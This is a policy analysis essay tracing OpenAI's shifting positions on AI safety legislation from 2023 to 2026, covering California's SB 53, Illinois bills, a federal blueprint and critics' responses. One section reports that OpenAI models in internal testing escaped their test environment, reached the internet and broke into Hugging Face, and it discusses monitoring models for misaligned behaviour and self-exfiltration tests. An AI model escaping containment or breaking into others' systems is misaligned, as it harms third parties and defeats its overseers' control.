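The Chamber of Progress, a trade group, opposed the bill, and two others, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet, opposed it unless legislators amended it. Tech Policy Press reports that the Chamber of Progress and the CCIA urged a veto and that both have some of the large AI companies as members, but it does not name those companies. This is too little evidence to attribute their campaign to OpenAI. There is also too little evidence to attribute to OpenAI the September amendments, which removed the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee says that legislators made these changes to address opponents' concerns, but does not credit any company.

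It is fairest to say that OpenAI sought an exemption from much of the bill, never formally opposed it and welcomed the result. OpenAI may well have supported the law once it was in force, but the word "supported" is misleading if it means that the company helped the bill to pass.

### The subpoenas

Lehane said OpenAI had "worked to improve" SB 53. That claim led Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, to complain publicly in October 2025 about the company's behavior. Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time staff, had co-sponsored the bill. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) gives Calvin's account alongside OpenAI's.

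In August a sheriff's deputy had served Calvin with a subpoena from OpenAI at his home, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. The company was in litigation with Elon Musk, a co-founder who accused it of abandoning its nonprofit mission, and Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. The subpoena also asked for Calvin's private communications about SB 53. Calvin said Encode had no funding from Musk and that OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Encode refused to hand over any documents, and according to Calvin, OpenAI did not pursue the matter.

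Kwon answered that Encode had chosen to support Musk and had not "fully disclosed" its funding, so it was reasonable to ask whether it was working with OpenAI's competitors. He added that subpoenas are a standard way to gather information in a lawsuit.

Both points are fair, and a group that takes a side in a case can expect questions about who funds it. But neither point explains why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a state bill, unless it suspected that Musk was also behind Encode's work on the bill. The San Francisco Standard had reported in September that OpenAI offered little evidence of funding from Musk. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, one of the two groups behind The OpenAI Files, received a similarly broad demand. He said he would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund him, but that it had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and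 former employee his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

Some of the criticism came from people who knew OpenAI well. Helen Toner, who had left its board after the failed attempt to remove Altman in 2023, praised some of the company's work but condemned "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in its policy work. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that he was possibly risking his career by saying "this doesn't seem great". He believed Musk really was out to get the company, but thought there were many productive ways to engage with a bill like SB 53.

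Achiam's criticism carries weight because he accepted OpenAI's view of Musk and still objected. It doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to frighten Encode away from the bill. If that was the aim, it failed, because Encode kept working on SB 53 until Newsom signed it. Calvin said he had stayed quiet until then so that the story would be about the merits of the bill.

### Google, Meta and Anthropic

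OpenAI's lobbying was similar to that of its largest competitors. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, compared the leading developers and found that Google, Meta and OpenAI had all lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act, opposed SB 1047 and supported federal preemption of state AI laws. It also linked Google and Meta, through trade groups, to opposition to New York's RAISE Act, a bill similar to SB 53, but recorded no such link for OpenAI.

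Anthropic was the exception. It cautiously supported SB 1047 after the bill was amended, lobbied against preemption in 2025, and then endorsed SB 53. Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, also backed SB 1047.

The institute had itself registered support for SB 53, so it was not neutral, and its summaries are not always precise. It reports that OpenAI opposed SB 1047 because of requirements such as third-party evaluations and incident reporting, but Kwon's letter mentions neither. However, Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) places the companies on the same sides of SB 1047 as the institute does.

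The comparison makes OpenAI look less unusual, but it does not show that the company was consistent. Altman's 2023 request for regulation sets a higher standard for OpenAI than for a company that had never made one. Anthropic's example also suggests that supporting these bills was practical for a frontier developer. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the requirements would formalise what it and other leading companies, including OpenAI, were already doing. Supporting the bill therefore required little change from Anthropic, and by the same reasoning would have required little from OpenAI.

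### Federal rules instead of state rules

OpenAI's main defence in both years was that it wanted federal regulation. The preference itself is neither new nor suspicious. Altman proposed a federal agency in 2023, and both Wiener and Anthropic agreed that national rules would be better than a patchwork of state laws. Wiener and Anthropic disagreed with OpenAI about what a state should do while Congress did nothing.

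If the defence was sincere, OpenAI should have been able to name the duties it wanted Congress to impose, and to back a bill that imposed them. It should also have wanted preemption to arrive with those duties, since a federal law that only cancels state rules leaves the public with neither state nor federal duties in force. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had shown little sign of any of this. It had endorsed bills on institutes, research and education, and had proposed a voluntary partnership that came with relief from state law. In August 2025 it was among the companies pressing the White House and Congress to block state regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025).

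OpenAI's language had also softened. In June 2023, Altman had written to senators about licensing "requirements". In its post about the letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had consistently argued for "consistent federal guidelines" and cited Altman's recent testimony. A company can ignore a guideline, but it can be forced out of business for breaking a licensing requirement.

Some evidence favours OpenAI. It signed the EU code early, though it had to obey the underlying law if it wanted to sell in Europe, and it let CAISI test its models when no law required it to. But neither step committed it to a binding American rule. OpenAI could have supported SB 53 without giving up the chance of a federal rule, because Congress could always override California later, as Saunders and Kokotajlo had pointed out about SB 1047.

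## OpenAI's calls for mandatory rules in 2026 and the response to them

Through 2025, OpenAI often said it wanted federal rules but named hardly any. Between May and September 2026, it endorsed a state bill with compulsory audits, published a plan for federal legislation, asked California to strengthen SB 53 and called for mandatory national safety requirements. In April, however, it was still backing an Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from lawsuits.

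### Two bills in Illinois

The April bill, SB 3444, covered disasters that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or caused more than $1 billion in property damage. A frontier developer would not have been liable for these unless it had acted "intentionally or recklessly", as Munis explained in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (2026). The protection extended to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons that a model helped someone make. Developers would have needed a public safety plan, but the bill had no means of enforcing this. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that the law usually ignores a company's state of mind when its activities are highly dangerous, so the bill set a very low standard for developers. Anthropic opposed the bill and supported a rival one that would have required incident reports.

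An OpenAI spokesperson told Wired that the company supported the bill's approach because it reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. Lehane later said that OpenAI's blanket support had been an oversight and that it had never supported the liability shield, according to *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. Lehane's denial is hard to reconcile with the fact that the shield was the bill's main benefit to developers and that OpenAI had asked the White House for protection from liability in March 2025. But the company did change its stated position, and its federal plan in June opposed "blanket safe harbors".

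OpenAI also endorsed a much stricter Illinois bill, SB 315. Like SB 53, it requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It adds a yearly independent audit, starting in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The state House passed the bill 110 to 0, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

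*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditors will check whether a company has complied with its own framework. They could report that OpenAI had broken its own rules, but not that the rules were too weak. Still, SB 315 was a real change from SB 53, from which legislators had removed audits the year before. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315 throughout its passage. OpenAI had sought an exemption from much of SB 53 and welcomed it only after Newsom signed it.

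### Reverse federalism

OpenAI described these state laws as part of a strategy it calls reverse federalism, in which states pass similar AI safety laws that Congress can then adopt nationally. The laws in California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement mechanisms, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. In July, Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) listed the elements other states should copy: a public safety framework with risk assessments, reporting of serious incidents, and independent audits.

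This abandoned much of OpenAI's argument against SB 1047, that frontier safety was the federal government's responsibility. But OpenAI still feared a patchwork of state laws. Lehane warned of "policy creep" if states went beyond the core elements, and said they should not manage major national security risks or conduct highly technical reviews. Under reverse federalism, OpenAI would therefore support a state that copied Illinois, but not one that set up its own testing agency.

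### How the June blueprint works

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, proposed that Congress require "the most capable frontier models" to be evaluated by CAISI before public release, but only once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. OpenAI proposed no threshold, but wanted the law to define one and to specify when a new version of a model needs another evaluation.

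CAISI would test what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. It could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would make that decision, publish CAISI's findings and explain its response to them. CAISI would have a legal deadline, and if it missed the deadline because it lacked people or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

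Besides the evaluation, large developers would have to pay for a yearly audit of their compliance, protect their unreleased models from theft and report critical safety incidents. Organisations certified by CAISI would carry out periodic technical assessments, looking first at recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of better AI) and at powerful models that companies use internally. Once this framework was in place, Congress would preempt state laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks". States could still pass laws on youth protection, electricity, the environment and AI education.

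OpenAI's blueprint would require evaluation but not prior approval. It goes well beyond the voluntary partnership OpenAI proposed in 2025, but falls short of the revocable licences Altman proposed in 2023. Eight days after the blueprint, Anthropic proposed a plan closer to Altman's 2023 proposal than OpenAI's own plan is. It called for a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed.

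OpenAI argued that CAISI should not have a veto because developers should stay responsible for their decisions and several kinds of expert are better than "a single institutional gatekeeper". It also wanted companies to be able to keep releasing models in small steps. Dean Ball, a policy writer who welcomed the blueprint, thought having a civilian agency test models mostly outside the classified system would keep testing from turning into licensing.

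This point has some merit, since CAISI is a young agency and could make expensive mistakes. However, OpenAI also wrote that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab", and its plan lets the lab that develops a model decide whether to release it. Concern about delay doesn't explain the missing veto either. Altman's 2025 case against prior approval depended on how long it would take, and the blueprint's deadline would cap the delay whether or not CAISI could block a model that did badly.

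Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique with the same title as the blueprint, points out that the deadline makes the requirement binding only as far as CAISI can keep up with releases. Congress could keep the requirement in law but make it ineffective by underfunding the agency. Khan, who wrote for the Institute for Security + Technology, a policy nonprofit, is more worried about the order of events. Congress could enact preemption quickly, but there are no agreed methods for measuring recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and no body of certified assessors. If preemption came first, state law would be gone before the federal system could work. OpenAI wrote that preemption should come "with this comprehensive federal framework in place", which is some protection, but a framework can be legally in place for years before anyone is able to run it.

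### Praise with conditions

Some of the people most inclined to distrust OpenAI liked the blueprint. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has long warned about catastrophic risk from AI, called it "highly reasonable" in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* and said it well exceeded his expectations. He thought it might be the least that someone with his concerns could accept, if the details were good. The missing veto troubled him less than it did other critics, because he expected that if an evaluation produced alarming results, the government would act and the major labs would cooperate, whatever CAISI's formal powers.

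That may be right about a result too alarming to ignore. It is less reassuring about a moderately alarming result, where a veto matters most because CAISI may see a serious risk while the developer, with a rival about to release, reads the same evidence differently.

Mowshowitz thought fines of a million dollars would not influence companies of this size, and that a federal government might enforce the rules selectively or not at all. He also feared that Congress would water down state laws that were already compromises, preempt everything to do with frontier risk and never return to the subject. Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, also liked much of the plan, according to Mowshowitz, but was extremely wary of accepting preemption.

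The fear about preemption had a basis in the draft Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had released in the same week as the blueprint. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it would override so much state law. Lehane called the representatives' work "a productive step forward" and said many of the draft's provisions deserved support.

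### From the Hugging Face break-in to "speed limits"

In July, OpenAI models in internal testing escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily; California's law did not cover it.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to make developers monitor models during training and evaluation and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. In *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, Constantin (2026) reported that the company was the first major lab to call for changes to the law. She noted that OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition fits the Hugging Face break-in well but would probably not cover a model that evaded OpenAI's control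 without touching anyone else's systems.

On 9 September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. He also endorsed four California bills that had already passed the legislature:

- SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks.
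- AB 1405 would regulate AI auditors.
- SB 1119 would protect children and teenagers who use companion chatbots.
- AB 1864 would make companies that synthesise genes follow federal screening standards.

In July he had discouraged states from taking on technical reviews, so his support for SB 813 shows how quickly the company's position was changing. He still preferred that the reviews be done at the federal level, but was now willing to let California start.

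The September proposals also went further than the blueprint, which concentrated on models that were about to be released. Lehane now wanted a legal duty to monitor models for misaligned behaviour and to notify the victim promptly when a model broke into another organisation's systems during development. He also wanted governments to set shared standards for "when and how development should slow or stop". If binding, those standards would be a stronger control than blocking a release. But Lehane did not say who would enforce them, and he pointed readers to the June blueprint as the path to a federal framework. When he wrote about stopping an unsafe system, he described the company doing it. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman* that a few days later Altman said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress and that "pacing is not stopping".

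The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that Obernolte introduced in July with Trahan among its cosponsors, would set uniform national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). On 15 September, Lehane told lawmakers at a roundtable that OpenAI supported the audit requirement. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for third-party assessments, though OpenAI backed only parts of the bill.

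Two days before the November midterm elections, Lehane told Axios that OpenAI would soon propose new mandatory safeguards, called "speed limits", to keep people in control of the most powerful systems. The phrase recalls the limit on yearly capability growth that Altman and his co-founders suggested in 2023. A speed limit that government could enforce would go further than anything in the blueprint, but *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gave no number for the limit and did not say who would enforce it.

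### OpenAI's explanations

Altman says Congress stopped pursuing AI regulation after 2023. He told Axios that he had expected lawmakers to create a "basic framework" after his first testimony: "I thought at that time that Congress was going to do something." He blamed the pace of the technology and the difficulty of regulating the right things without slowing innovation, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*.

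Congress's inaction explains why there was no law, but critics are asking about OpenAI's conduct. The company spent part of those years asking for voluntary arrangements, and when a senator asked Altman about prior approval in 2025, he called it "disastrous". Congress may have done nothing even without this encouragement from OpenAI.

Lehane's explanation is better. He wrote that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the California bills before and was supporting them "after reconsidering in light of the recent jump in capabilities". He admits a change and gives a reason that outsiders can check. The July break-in was real, and OpenAI had rated its new Astra model as the first to reach the company's "critical" level of cyber capability. The reason also fits Altman's position in 2023 that the strictest rules should wait for more dangerous models.

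But if the models have become that dangerous, OpenAI's 2023 position calls for more than the company is now requesting. One test Altman proposed then was whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. The July models got out of a test environment and into another company's systems without needing to copy themselves. Under Altman's proposal, a model that failed such a test would have stayed off the market, whereas OpenAI's 2026 proposals would have the developer monitor the model, report the incident and then decide for itself what to do.

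Politics may have mattered too. VandeHei and Allen presented the November plans as preparation for a harsher political climate in Washington, with Democrats likely to win the House, and described some of the proposals as repackaged. Lehane told them the urgency came from advancing capabilities. Both explanations could be true. The July incident came well before the election, but OpenAI's requests in 2023 and 2025 had also matched the mood in Washington.

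### Testing the criticisms

Two essays in Tech Policy Press accused OpenAI of proposing what it had fought. Both appeared in April, before the blueprint, and responded to an earlier OpenAI paper on industrial policy. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, noted that OpenAI's calls for audits and incident reporting resembled parts of SB 1047. He allowed for a sympathetic reading, in which OpenAI had objected to a state acting or to the details of the bill. OpenAI's support for reverse federalism weakens the first defence, because it now wants states to act. Salvaggio also complained that OpenAI was diverting attention to imaginary future problems, but that complaint looked weak after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

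In *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'*, Nemitz (2026), a former European Commission official, wrote that OpenAI and other large companies had weakened the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. He said that if OpenAI meant what it wrote, it should begin by reversing its opposition to binding safety laws. Within five months, it had partly done so. His account of the company's past conduct still stands, but it can no longer show that OpenAI's support for regulation is only talk.

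The August proposals also revived the complaint about regulatory capture. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which specialises in AI control systems, told Fortune that they could create a "moat" around established companies, because newer firms lack the money for staff, monitoring tools and review committees. SB 53's revenue threshold would spare most startups, so the objection is stronger for companies about to cross it. OpenAI had already paid for stronger monitoring after the break-in, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research", so a law that made competitors do the same would cost it relatively little. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Kimura accepted the rules might be needed anyway, and the incident supports that view.

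A more serious charge is that AI companies now want to write the regulation they can no longer prevent. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that in mid-September OpenAI was the most supportive of the leading companies towards bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical and said the talks risked letting the industry police itself. On 16 September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Encode wrote to senators, asking that government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards and that states be allowed to go beyond them (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

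OpenAI responds that democratic governments should make the rules. Lehane wrote that frontier labs now largely set their own, and that industry standards should complement federal law, not replace it. Yet the state laws that OpenAI wants to make national mostly hold companies to frameworks they write themselves, and under the blueprint, CAISI would work out its measurements of self-improvement with developers. Some of this is unavoidable, because the companies know their models best. A law could draw on their knowledge and still let officials decide how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI has not clearly asked for that, and this criticism holds up better than the others after the events of 2026.

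### Leading the Future

Critics also judge OpenAI by the politics of its president and co-founder, Greg Brockman. He and his wife Anna support Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates). In *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, Stan (2026) wrote that super PACs backed by Brockman and the venture capital firm a16z were spending heavily for a national framework that would override state AI rules, while Lehane was praising the states.

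The day before it released the blueprint, OpenAI addressed the matter in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). It said that the Brockmans acted in a personal capacity, that the company neither directs Leading the Future nor has visibility into its operations, and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". It also said that it had given nothing to super PACs or candidates.

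There is no good reason to treat Brockman's donations as OpenAI's. But the disavowal separates their aims less than it seems to, since the blueprint would also lead to federal preemption of state laws. Stan observed that OpenAI's support for state laws no longer contradicts its president's support for overriding them once the company asks for mandatory federal rules. The strength of the federal rules then matters, because the state laws would disappear. OpenAI has publicly committed to audits, testing and incident reports as part of the bargain. It cannot make the same promise for a group it says it does not direct, and Mowshowitz made his approval of the blueprint depend partly on the super PACs adopting it too.
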